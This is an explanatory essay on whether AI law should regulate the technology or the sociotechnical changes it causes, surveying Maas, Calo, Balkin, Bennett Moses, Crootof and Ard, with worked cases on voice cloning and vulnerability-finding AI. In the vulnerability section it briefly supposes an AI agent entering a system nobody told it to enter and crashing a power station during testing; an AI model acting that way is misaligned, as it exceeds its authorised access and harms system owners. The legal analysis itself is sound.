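# Should AI Law Regulate the Technology Itself or the Sociotechnical Changes It Causes?

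## What a law can regulate when it regulates a technology

AI law is the body of statutes, regulations and court decisions that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Its drafters must choose what to regulate, which could be AI models, the companies that train them, particular uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis, or conduct such as fraud, whatever tools the offender used. Since the 1990s, when the debate was about the internet, legal scholars have disagreed about how far the technology itself should guide this choice. One of them, Matthijs Maas, argues in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* that regulators should base their reasoning on how AI changes the way people act and hold power.

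A legislature could respond to voice-cloning fraud in several ways. Suppose a fraudster takes a short recording of a woman's voice, perhaps from a video she posted, and uses a speech model to generate new sentences in that voice. He then phones her father, or her bank, and asks for money. The legislature could address the model, for instance by requiring an inaudible watermark in everything it generates. It could address the developer, for instance by requiring it to check that speakers consent before their voices are copied. It could address the impersonation, though a new law may add little here, since tricking someone out of money is fraud with or without software. Or it could address the fact that a voice no longer proves who is speaking, by forbidding banks to release money based on a voice alone.

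That fact is a sociotechnical change: a change in what people can do, how they relate or who holds power that comes about as people use a technology. The father could reasonably trust his daughter's voice as long as nobody else could produce it. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, explains that lawmakers write each rule with a typical situation in mind. When the social use of a technology changes how that situation works, the rule may stop serving its purpose, even if nobody has amended it. For example, a rule that lets banks identify customers by voice assumes that callers can't sound like someone else.

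A law has a rationale, a target and a trigger. The rationale is the reason lawmakers need the law, the target is what its duties are meant to control, and the trigger is the fact that brings someone under it. Suppose a statute requires every company that sells voice cloning to obtain the speaker's recorded consent. The rationale is that people lose money because a voice no longer proves who is speaking, the target is the company's conduct, and the trigger is the sale of a cloning service. Now suppose a statute requires every bank to confirm telephone transfers through a second channel. The rationale is the same, but the target is the bank's identity checks, the trigger is a transfer requested by phone, and the text never mentions AI. Proving that a sociotechnical change calls for a new law therefore does not establish what the law should control or whom it should cover.

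### Whether a technology has qualities that law should follow

Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, made the classic objection to technology-specific law in a speech at a 1996 conference on the internet. *Technology Law* (2025), a textbook by Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, excerpts the speech. Easterbrook said that many cases concern the sale of horses and others concern people kicked by horses, but that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow, because the way to learn the law of a specialised field is to study general rules. He added that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, so lawyers should be slow to prescribe rules.

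*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) still defends the objection. It opposes enacting a statute for each new technological threat, arguing that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation brings biased enforcement and regulatory capture (an industry's hold over its own regulator). By contrast, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that general principles can no longer handle AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks, which require technology-specific governance. But one of their examples counts against this view, because the risk changes with the use while the technology may stay the same. They write that a customer-service chatbot poses little risk until someone repurposes it for mental health advice.

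Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, built a more careful case for exceptionalism, the view that a technology has special qualities that call for new law or new institutions. The argument of Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformative technology has essential qualities, which set it apart from earlier technologies and from its own components, and which drive the legal disputes around it.
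2. The essential qualities of robotics are embodiment, emergence and social valence.
3. The internet's essential qualities were connection, collaboration and control.
4. So robotics will raise legal problems that the law of the internet did not settle.
5. Some of these problems call for systematic change to law or legal institutions, if society is to preserve its existing balance of values or deliberately replace it.
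6. A technology that requires such change is exceptional, and robotics is therefore exceptional.

Embodiment means that robots combine freely copied code with the ability to do physical harm. Courts have spared software makers most liability, partly through a doctrine that bars tort claims for purely economic loss, and nobody thinks of suing Microsoft when Word freezes and destroys a manuscript. Claims for physical injuries, such as a broken leg, are harder to dismiss. Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody predicted, and it complicates negligence law because an injured person must normally show that the injury was foreseeable. Calo uses "social valence" to mean that people respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living things, as when a soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue one.

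Calo uses a moderate standard for calling a technology legally exceptional. Some early writers thought the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. Calo's standard does not require that much, but it does require more than technology-specific laws, which dozens of American states already had for robots. His precedents are the railway, which helped to spread negligence as the measure of liability, and radio, which got its own federal commission. For robotics, he suggests three possible legal changes: a minor criminal offence of deploying a machine capable of a specific harm that then occurs, a smaller role for foreseeability in tort, and a new agency.

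The argument depends mainly on its fifth premise, which is only partly about robots. Whether the law needs systematic change also depends on what the law already provides and which values people want to keep. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, makes this point in a reply, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He argues that robots' capacity to injure stands out to lawyers because judges had earlier chosen to limit liability for economic loss and Congress had given online services immunities. If they had chosen otherwise, a robot's body would matter less. Systems without a body can also cause serious harm, as automated trading can by destabilising a securities market. Balkin grants that emergence looks closer to an essential quality, but argues that it too matters to lawyers only because existing doctrine has no easy answer to it.

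He also argues from the internet's history. In 1991, when people used the internet mostly for e-mail and file exchange, an observer might have called anonymity and indifference to borders its essential features. By 1999 states had shown that they could control much of the traffic, and people worried instead about filtering and surveillance. A few years later the internet's most prominent feature was how easily it let people organise. Users kept finding new things to do with the technology and fighting over them, and each time a different feature became prominent. A law based on the internet's apparent essential features in 1991 would soon have been out of date.

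Calo and Balkin are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Calo writes that the possibilities and experiences an architecture creates matter more for law than the architecture itself, and Balkin would hardly object. They differ over whether a lawmaker can identify the important features early and expect them to last, which affects how a statute is written. A drafter who follows Calo's article defines the robot by its capacity to sense, process and act upon the world, and ties duties to the qualities that cause trouble. A drafter who follows Balkin starts from a relationship. When people put a machine in the place of a human being and it injures someone, this drafter asks which of the humans behind it should pay: the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer or the programmer.

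Balkin's approach handles voice cloning better than Calo's. Under Calo's definition, a technology does not act "merely by providing information in an intelligible format". He allows for borderline cases, but a statute built on that definition would probably miss a speech model that has no body but helps to empty a bank account. Balkin's approach has drawbacks too. Companies can plan more easily under a definition than under rules that depend on shifting social relations, and a legislature that waits for the important uses to become settled may find that powerful firms have already decided what they are.

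Calo has since restated his position in a book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, which he discussed in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. The book sets out four steps for analysing a technology:

1. Define it, separating what is essential to it from what is contingent.
2. Assess its effects on the people and institutions it touches.
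3. Analyse the legal consequences against a stated set of values.
4. Recommend an intervention that someone has the power to carry out.

The search for essential features therefore remains, but as the first step in a longer inquiry, and the demand for stated values makes explicit the assumption in the fifth premise of 2015. Calo also told Hendrix that he is not an exceptionalist in the sense of thinking technology different from other social facts, such as religion or race, though it is distinctive in that people perceive it as inevitable. He was speaking about technology in general and did not withdraw the claim that robotics in particular may need new institutions.

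Calo's best example in the interview shows what can happen when a law defines a technology by the wrong essential features. In 2011, after Google had approached the state with its own driverless car, Nevada passed a pioneering law that covered any car in which a computer did what a driver would otherwise do. This definition suited Google, whose computer did all the driving. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that it also covered cars with lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking, so their customers' cars would need special licence plates and a bond of 10 million dollars. The law was overinclusive, meaning that it covered more than its purpose required. By Calo's account, Nevada had to repeal it within a year and start again.

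### Why "technology" makes a poor target

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, would trace Nevada's trouble to the question its legislators asked. In her view, most new technologies need no law of their own. Killing is murder, she notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. The category "technology" is too loose to explain why a few technologies do cause legal trouble. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) points out that people use the word for tools, factories, applied science and the study of all these, and that a lawyer learns nothing from grouping together every case that involves a technical object. Easterbrook made the same point about horses, but Bennett Moses draws a different conclusion from it. She concludes that the technologies that do trouble the law all let people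 do things they could not do before, as in vitro fertilisation did and the electric can opener did not.

She made the criticism explicit in the subtitle of a 2013 article, "Problems with 'Technology' as a Regulatory Target", and stated her alternative in a later handbook chapter that Leenes (2026) quotes at length in *Regulating the new*. She argued that lawmakers should ask how existing law ought to change, rather than how to regulate a technology, given changes in the things people make, the activities they can and do carry out, and the "sociotechnical networks" they assemble. This approach is wider than that of her 2007 article, which dealt with technologies that prompt legal change "by their very existence" and set aside effects that reach the law only through a long chain of social and economic consequences. The wider approach includes changes caused by the railways that a law about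 locomotives would not have covered. American towns kept their own local time, and Buffalo at one point had three times and Pittsburgh six, until the railways needed a common one. Rail freight also gave rise to monopolies of national size.

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that recur from one technology to the next into four types, as an alternative to writing a separate law for each technology.

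New conduct made possible by a technology may require special rules because it clashes with existing values or needs coordination or support. Governments have responded with bans, limits, traffic rules and subsidies.

*Uncertainty about how existing law applies.* When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and decided by their best interests. The state's supreme court held in the end that they were neither persons nor property, and balanced the parents' interests instead. The word "mother" came apart in a similar way once one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child. (Other writers use "legal uncertainty" more broadly, to include doubt about whether the law still serves its aims or who should decide.)

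A rule about a technology can fit its purpose badly. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep out noise and fumes, would prohibit an imaginary silent car that bounces harmlessly off people. The ban might also be underinclusive, covering less than its purpose requires, if noisy hovercars could fly over the grass.

A rule may become *obsolete* because its premise has stopped being true. In 1872 California presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent, which made sense before there were blood tests for paternity. The rule about voices and banks is another example.

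Similar defects exist in laws unaffected by new technology. Bennett Moses treats those caused by technological change as special because a careful drafter can settle in advance whether roller skates count as vehicles, but cannot provide for a machine that nobody has imagined. For the same reason, she doubts that legal language can ever be fully neutral between technologies.

One of her examples complicates the claim that technology is a bad target for regulation. American courts in the nineteenth century held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job, reasoning that the workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers then put the companies in the better position, yet only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required specific safety equipment and barred companies that failed to fit it from arguing that workers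 had accepted the risk. Congress was responding to a change in who could prevent deaths, but the statute it passed also regulated the hardware.

A pathogen is a harder test, because the hazard seems to lie in the thing itself. Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, can kill whatever the intentions of the person handling it, and a law that applied only after a harmful use would come too late. Governments therefore control possession. American laboratories must register with federal authorities before they hold variola or any other pathogen on an official list. This rule targets the material, and the presence of a listed pathogen triggers it. Bennett Moses can accept this, since she allows that a ban on a particular technology is sometimes appropriate, but the case shows that her objection to technology as a target has exceptions. Controlling the thing is sensible where one release could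 be irreversible and good intentions do little to reduce the danger.

Her claim is stronger as a claim about the rationale for regulation. While smallpox still circulated and many people were immune, one more vial of the virus added little to the danger. After vaccination had eradicated the disease and countries stopped vaccinating, the same vial could start an epidemic because hardly anyone was immune. Later, DNA synthesis let laboratories build poxviruses from ordered fragments, so guarding the freezers was no longer enough to keep people from obtaining the virus. A lawmaker who studied only the properties of variola would have missed both changes. Possessing a speech model, by contrast, is very weak evidence that anyone is in danger, since people who have lost their speech use cloned voices to talk to their families.

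## Maas's case for starting from sociotechnical change

Maas builds on the work of the law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), they reject the question of whether a technology is exceptional, on which Calo built his case. They complain that lawyers who ask it study one technology at a time and keep reinventing the same regulatory ideas. In their view, new technologies raise familiar legal uncertainties in new settings. The uncertainty may come from a new object, a newly important actor, or something people could not do before. For example, landing a drone on a neighbour's lawn is trespass, but it is less clear whether flying one over the lawn every day is.

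They propose three steps:

1. Identify the kind of uncertainty. An application uncertainty is about whether and how existing law applies. A normative uncertainty is about whether the law can still achieve its aims. An institutional uncertainty is about who has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide.
2. Choose how permissive or precautionary to be.
3. Respond by extending existing law, writing new law or reassessing the whole regulatory regime.

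An autonomous vehicle on a highway raises all three uncertainties. Legislators wrote speed limits for human drivers, so the application question is whether the limits bind a car that drives itself. If they do, the normative question is whether they should. A limit that exists because people react slowly may make little sense for a computer, whereas a limit meant to reduce pollution makes as much sense as before. The institutional question is who should decide. A court can extend the limit to the new cars but lacks a legislature's general power to make law. A legislature lacks the expertise of the federal road safety agency, which may itself know little about robotics.

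Settling one uncertainty can create another. If a court applies every traffic rule to autonomous vehicles to avoid leaving a gap, some of the rules will be overinclusive. People also talk past each other when they have different uncertainties in mind. In Crootof and Ard's example, one person asks whether Uber drivers are employees under current law, while another asks whether treating them as employees would be fair and efficient.

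Lawmakers often take the second step, choosing between a permissive and a precautionary approach, without noticing it. Crootof and Ard think they should choose deliberately, because the choice decides who has to seek a change in the law. Under a permissive approach, companies can sell a technology until the law stops them, so the people it harms have to campaign for a rule. Under a precautionary approach, the companies have to campaign for permission. The two groups are rarely equally good at campaigning. Suppose voice cloning is legal by default and fraudsters use it to take a few thousand dollars from each of 50,000 families. The families don't know one another, while the companies that sell the software are few and already employ lobbyists. A rule that is too lax could therefore last for years, whereas the companies would have a strong reason to get an overly strict one relaxed. The imbalance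 can also favour strict rules, as when a well-organised taxi trade opposes an app that would save each of a million passengers a little money. The argument therefore does not favour precaution in general, but it gives lawmakers a reason to ask whether the people harmed by each kind of mistake would be able to get it corrected.

The third step depends heavily on analogy. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) notes that different regulators have classified cryptocurrencies as a currency, a security and a commodity. Each analogy brings its own body of rules, and Crootof and Ard warn that an early choice can become entrenched unless someone re-examines it. Reassessing the regime is appropriate when technological change has exposed the limits of the existing mode of regulation, so that neither a better analogy nor another statute will help.

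Michael Madison, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, considers the framework a tool for understanding rather than a method for reaching a judgment. It helps a lawmaker see what is uncertain about a speed limit, but the lawmaker still has to decide what the limit should be.

### From legal uncertainty to kinds of AI problem

Maas, now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, applies this way of thinking to AI in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), his chapter in the Oxford handbook. He begins with two existing approaches, which he considers important but often siloed. Technology-centred approaches deal with individual AI applications. Law-centred approaches start from an existing field of law and examine how AI affects it.

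One program might screen job applicants, another score borrowers and a third flag welfare claimants for suspected fraud. A technology-centred legislature might write a law about the first because a scandal has drawn attention to it. A law-centred one would leave the three to employment, credit and administrative law. Either way, lawmakers may overlook that people in all three situations can't find out why the decision went against them or contest it. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) describes a similar criticism in Maas's later work. According to that criticism, people who focus on what is new about a model tend to underestimate its continuity with old problems such as market power and inequality, and laws divided by application address visible symptoms rather than patterns that recur across sectors.

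That later work is *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book of more than 600 pages that grew out of his doctoral thesis. It divides AI into four layers:

- *Techniques* are the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions faster or more accurate. For voice cloning, these include neural networks trained on recorded speech.
- *Capabilities* are the functions that the techniques produce and that can complement or replace human performance, such as speaking new sentences in a particular person's voice.
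- *Applications* are uses of a capability in a particular domain. A publisher can use a cloned voice for audiobooks, and a fraudster can use it to phone someone's father.
- *Sociotechnical impacts* are the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. A voice no longer proves who is speaking.

The layers are worth separating because they can change at different speeds. Hopster and Maas argue that AI would have extensive effects on society even if technical progress stopped (which they consider implausible), because existing techniques would still spread to more people and into more infrastructure. A regulator who monitored only the first layer would miss these effects. Conversely, engineers can greatly improve a technique without changing anything legally relevant.

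Maas therefore needs a test for when a change gives lawmakers "a meaningful rationale for new regulation", since he does not think novelty is enough. According to Rayón-Viña, the need to intervene arises in certain critical situations, which Maas sorts into six "problem logics", or recurring types of AI problem. Combined with Crootof and Ard's framework, this suggests that the change must create a problem of one of these types and that existing law must deal with it badly or uncertainly. By this test, voice cloning justifies new rules for banks that identify customers by voice, but not a new fraud offence.

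An earlier paper Maas co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas, Danaher and colleagues, 2020), set a higher bar by reserving the label "legally disruptive" for technologies that can displace core legal presumptions or distort how a legal system functions. Crootof and Ard saw no need for such a threshold, since any technology can, as its uses change, raise all the uncertainties they identify. Without a threshold, however, the test becomes easy to pass. The six types are so broad that almost any important use of AI fits at least one, so the test depends mostly on its second part.

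The names in the table are Maas's, while the definitions, examples and responses are illustrations.

| Problem logic | What makes it a problem | Example | A response that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical challenge | A use of AI conflicts with people's rights or values | A hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men | A ban on discrimination and a right to contest the decision |
| Security threat | Someone attacks with AI, or attacks an AI system | A fraudster clones a daughter's voice | Criminal penalties and better identity checks |
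| Safety risk | A system causes harm that nobody intended | A driverless car fails to recognise a stopped lorry | Tests before sale and liability after a crash |
| Structural shift | AI changes incentives or the balance of power, even if every system works as intended | Two armies automate their responses because each fears being slower | An agreement, since neither can safely stop alone |
| Common benefit | A valuable use lacks a supplier because nobody can earn enough from it | A tool to diagnose a disease of poor countries has few paying customers | Public funding or shared data |
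| Governance disruption | AI undermines the law or institutions that should govern it | A weapon chooses its own targets, and no person seems responsible for an unlawful killing | New legal concepts or procedures |

The fifth type matters for the test because it lets a missed benefit justify regulation, as a harm can. The sixth is the least familiar. Hopster and Maas distinguish first-order problems, which lawmakers can solve with existing norms, from second-order disruptions, which cast doubt on the norms themselves. How the laws of war apply to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem. But some scholars argue that such weapons break the link between a killing and a responsible person. If they do, the laws of war may no longer work as their drafters assumed, and applying them more carefully would not help.

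### A worked case: AI that finds software vulnerabilities

The scheme is easier to judge when applied to a hard case. One such case is AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. The analysis is again an illustration, not Maas's.

The techniques include training language models on code and letting them run programs to test their guesses. The capability is finding software flaws and often writing the code to exploit them. The applications range from a volunteer repairing a free software library to a criminal gang breaking into a hospital. The sociotechnical impact is that a scarce skill becomes common, when software security partly depended on its scarcity. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the vendor privately and give it some months to fix it before they publish. This makes sense as long as nobody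 else is likely to find the flaw first. Hospitals keep old equipment running partly because few skilled attackers have had time for them.

The security threat is the most obvious problem. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, so another criminal offence would add little. Requiring vendors to repair flaws faster, or giving defenders access to a powerful model before the public, would help more. But the same capability offers a common benefit, since it could make widely used free software much safer. The volunteers who maintain that software earn nothing from the extra repairs, which is an argument for public funding. A safety risk arises when an AI agent tests a working power station and accidentally crashes it. Requiring such tests to be run on copies would address this risk.

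The structural shift is a change in the incentives of rival governments. A government that knows of a flaw in another country's network might once have kept it secret for years. If the other country can now find and repair the flaw any day, the government has a reason to use it soon. The ethical challenge is about privacy, since flaws that are easier to find make it easier for the police or a jealous husband to read someone's phone.

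Governance disruption could affect the law on hacking. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on Maas's book, Chesterman (2026) recalls that the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, made people liable to jail for sharing a password with a spouse. A statute that broad could deter people who use AI in good faith to look for security flaws. It could also be hard to apply if an AI agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended.

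One sociotechnical change therefore supports duties on hospitals, vendors, users and model developers. The problem logics explain why a single rule would not be enough, but not which of these duties matter most. The case for acting on developers is that attackers and defenders can use the same model, so it matters who gets it first. Chesterman reports that the Trump administration provided for voluntary government scrutiny of developers' frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) before release. It did so because of cybersecurity concerns, which had grown after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview. The process for measuring the models was classified.

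### Choosing what to regulate, and when

Maas's chapter draws lessons for the triage, tailoring, timing and design of AI policy. Triage means focusing limited attention on the most socially disruptive changes, which are not always the most technically impressive ones. For example, a regulator with ten staff might study a cheap voice cloner and ignore a model that writes better poetry. Tailoring means fitting the response to the problem, including choosing whether to act upstream, on model developers, or downstream, on the companies and people who use the models. Chesterman notes that the book uses past examples to illustrate the advantages and drawbacks of both.

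Timing is harder, because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but can't foresee the consequences. By the time the consequences are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is much harder. Attention to sociotechnical change does not remove the dilemma, and Hopster and Maas themselves say that it is often even harder to anticipate how people will use a technology than to predict its development. But a regulator can look for early signs in the fourth layer, such as the first banks that stop accepting voice identification, instead of waiting for a technical milestone or a disaster.

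A law should therefore leave room for revision. In a summary of his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change* (2020), Maas writes that changes in AI capabilities and uses will put constant pressure on earlier treaties, institutions and norms to adapt. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* (2025), he gives the precedent of the United States, which revised its thresholds for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. Lawmakers who use such a number need a quick way to change it. Rules about effects need revision too, though usually for other reasons, such as a new way of causing the same harm.

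Maas's argument leaves room for regulating at layers other than the fourth. The chapter recommends that policymakers "complement" technology-centred and law-centred approaches with attention to sociotechnical change, so a statute about facial recognition or an amendment to liability law may still be the right result. The book goes further for what Maas calls advanced AI, a category that covers wider risks of misuse, mistakes and systemic harm. According to Chesterman, Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because the techniques have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to identifiable harms. Red lines have worked better historically, but they require drafters to specify the harm they want to prevent. Maas proposes to focus on capabilities, which belong to the second layer.

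The proposal is consistent with his starting point as long as we distinguish why a regulator acts from what it regulates. A regulator can worry about a change in who can break into hospitals and still control the capability that causes it. The proposal does rule out the popular reading that Maas wants the law to leave the technology alone and deal only with its effects. The book is mainly about international governance, though he says that many of its insights, including those on when, where and how to regulate AI, also apply to domestic law.

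### Who can do the analysis, and who can act on it

Rayón-Viña doubts that many public administrations could use the framework, because they lack the analytical skill and coordination across sectors that it demands. The vulnerability case supports this doubt. To analyse it properly, a government would need people who understand hospital equipment, unpaid software maintenance, criminal law and military planning to work together.

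Maas has two possible answers. First, triage saves effort, since a regulator who can tell which changes matter may safely ignore many of the others. But somebody must have the expertise to do the triage. Second, governments can draw on epistemic communities, networks of experts with recognised authority on a policy question. Rayón-Viña takes this answer from the book's seventh chapter, but replies that Maas does not explain in detail how such expert capacity would develop, or who would fund and oversee the experts who translate his theory into regulation. Relying on them also raises an institutional uncertainty of the kind Crootof and Ard describe, because an expert network may be competent to answer a question but lack the legitimacy to decide it.

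The objection is less damaging if lawmakers do the hard analysis mainly when they write or revise a law. A legislature could study how hospital security changes when vulnerabilities become cheap to find, then enact a simple duty, such as a deadline for installing security fixes, that an inspector can check without knowing any theory. But a simple rule will fit some cases badly, and somebody still has to notice when it has stopped working.

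Chesterman objects that Maas barely discusses the shift of power from public to private hands. A few companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, such as what to build and when to release it. Chesterman finds the word "we" more than 400 times in the book and asks who is supposed to act. Rayón-Viña similarly complains that Maas says too little about who gains and loses from each reform.

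Maas's texts answer part of this. His fourth layer explicitly includes power structures, and a company's growing control over other people's choices would count as a structural shift. He also acknowledges "a strong private sector dynamic" and briefly discusses regulatory capture. But in these passages he treats power mostly as something AI affects, or as a matter of who takes part in international institutions. Chesterman argues that power also determines whether anyone will adopt the law that the analysis recommends. Crootof and Ard's argument about the burden of seeking legal change is more helpful, because it requires lawmakers to consider how well each side can organise. Maas's framework would be stronger if it included that question.

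The objection is most serious for international law, which has no legislature that can bind companies directly. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, the member states of the United Nations committed to making their digital legislation comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. A national government has more power over companies in its territory. American export controls on advanced chips have limited who can obtain the computing power to develop frontier systems. In January 2025, the Biden administration also adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman adds that a few firms control the main chokepoints in frontier AI, from computing power to deployment. On Maas's own terms,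 that concentration is a sociotechnical change, and it could justify duties on those firms regardless of what their customers do with the models.

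## Technology-neutral law and rules for particular uses

Many lawyers and companies would oppose duties of that kind. Some would leave AI to general law that doesn't mention it, such as the law of negligence, fraud and discrimination. Others accept that AI needs its own statutes but want the duties to depend on what people use a system for. These two positions are easy to confuse because both reject duties triggered by the model itself.

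In hiring, a general law against sex discrimination binds an employer who rejects women, whether a manager or a program sorted the applications. A use-based AI law might require every company that sells CV-sorting software to test it for bias before an employer can buy it. People who trust the discrimination law may find this testing duty pointless, but its supporters probably think the discrimination law does little for applicants who never learn that a program lowered their ranking.

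Maas disagrees with advocates of technology-neutral law because neutrality concerns how to word a law, and he starts with the reason for having one. He could accept a neutral text, such as a duty on banks to confirm telephone transfers, but only after someone had checked whether the assumptions behind the old rule still held. Use-based law is closer to his view, since many sociotechnical changes first appear in particular uses, but it is poorly suited to changes that no single use causes, such as the pressure on rival armies to automate.

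### How neutral a rule should be

Lawmakers who ask for neutrality may want different things. Bert-Jaap Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, identified four aims, which Crootof and Ard summarise:

1. The law should achieve a particular effect.
2. It should treat equivalent conduct alike, for instance online and offline.
3. It should not favour one technology over another that has similar effects.
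4. It should last, without hindering new technology or needing constant revision.

These aims can conflict. A law that treats a human mimic and a voice-cloning program alike serves the second aim. It may fail the first if the desired effect is less fraud, because a program can make thousands of calls a day and a mimic only a few. A legislator therefore learns little from asking whether a law is neutral until it is clear which aim matters.

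Neutrality is also a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard compare four rules for a park: a ban on AK-47s, a ban on guns, a ban on weapons, and a ban on activities that might hurt others. Each rule covers more than the one before it but gives less guidance. The first clearly applies to a visitor carrying an AK-47, but it is less clear whether the third covers a kitchen knife brought for a picnic, or the fourth a rough game of football. A similar scale for voice fraud could start with a ban on one cloning program, then widen to all such programs, all synthetic speech, and finally any deception about who is speaking.

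A technology-neutral rule can still be precise. A nighttime noise limit of 50 decibels mentions no technology and is easy to apply. A rule about a particular technology can also be vague, such as an ordinance telling people with leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy". Rwanda wrote safety rules for civilian drones that set the required performance and let companies decide how to meet it. For example, an official might specify how quickly a drone must stop without specifying the brake. This approach combines some of the clarity of a specific rule with the flexibility of a neutral one, provided that regulators can measure the result they want, which is much easier for a drone's stopping time than for a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager.

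A rule's wording also determines who settles the hard cases. A specific rule keeps that power with the legislature or agency that wrote it, while a general rule passes much of it to judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies, who decide later what the words cover. By then they know what the technology does, but they may stretch the rule far from its purpose. For example, Section 230, an American statute that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, exists largely to protect free speech, but Airbnb invoked it against local limits on short-term lets. General wording can also postpone a dispute, since states may agree that weapons need "meaningful human control" while disagreeing widely about what that requires.

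Paul Ohm, an American scholar of surveillance law, considers the short life of technology-specific rules an advantage, though drafters usually regard it as their main defect. In a passage that Crootof and Ard quote, he observes that a law governing only the telephone will not govern the internet, so it lapses when people move to the new technology. The legislature must then decide again, with better information, without having had to guess an expiry date for the first law.

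Ohm's argument works best for laws that give the state a power. If a statute lets the police tap telephones, and criminals then switch to another technology, the police have to ask the legislature for a new power, and the public can debate it. When a law that protects people lapses, they are exposed until the legislature acts. A ban on cloning voices with one kind of neural network would stop protecting the father as soon as engineers found another method. Specific rules also don't always lapse when they should. Crootof and Ard cite a New York law that requires public lifts to have a seat for the operator. Lifts no longer need operators, but the rule still applies to them because they are still lifts.

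### Leaving AI to general law and the courts

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends technology-neutral law in *Law Proofing the Future*. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate, with examples from the printing press to the lift and ChatGPT. In his view, the law already has the tools it needs for AI: compensation for wrongful harm, freedom of contract, due process and criminal punishment. Judges can extend them case by case. Dickinson does not rule out new law, but he wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

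His argument is mainly about institutions. He cites unreliable forecasts, regulatory capture and the difficulty of keeping rules up to date. Amending rules is so slow and legally risky that American agencies often rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, for which the public can less easily hold them to account. This difficulty is also a problem for Maas, who wants laws that leave room for revision.

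Some evidence supports the worry about capture. Crootof and Ard report that in 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created the category of "transportation network companies", which gave Uber and Lyft fewer obligations than taxi firms. But the Airbnb case shows that a company can also use a broad law to its advantage in court, and large companies can afford many lawsuits. Dickinson gives good reasons to distrust legislatures, but would also need to show that courts would do better.

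The strongest objection is that courts usually act after the harm. Dickinson could reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand, but that depends on victims being able to find out who harmed them, prove it and collect the money. General law deters least when they can't. The father who sent money to a cloned voice is unlikely to find the fraudster, an applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, and no laboratory could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

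Old rules can also contain hidden assumptions about old technology, as speed limits written for human drivers do. Landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", a doctrine that assumed nobody could make practical use of the sky. American courts abandoned it when aeroplanes arrived. Dickinson could count this as a success because judges corrected the law without a statute, but judges had also developed the doctrine they were revising. A court has much less freedom to ignore a speed limit set by a legislature. His position is therefore strongest for judge-made law about harms that victims can trace and a defendant can repair.

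A law that is not about AI can still apply to harm caused with AI. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission opened an investigation into X over its AI tool Grok in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services whether a person or a model made the images. The EU later also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban fills a gap, because a law about platforms does little against an app whose users keep the images on their own phones.

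### The case for regulating uses

IBM has asked for use-based AI legislation since before most governments had any. Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should regulate the deployment of AI in specific uses rather than the technology itself. IBM calls this "precision regulation". The approach suits a company that sells AI to other businesses, because some of the duties would fall on its customers, but there are also independent arguments for it.

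Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of phishing e-mails in their 2024 essay "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property". A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. Blocking every persuasive e-mail would frustrate honest users, but blocking none would help fraudsters. E-mail providers can examine the links and the sender, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on them to defend against phishing.

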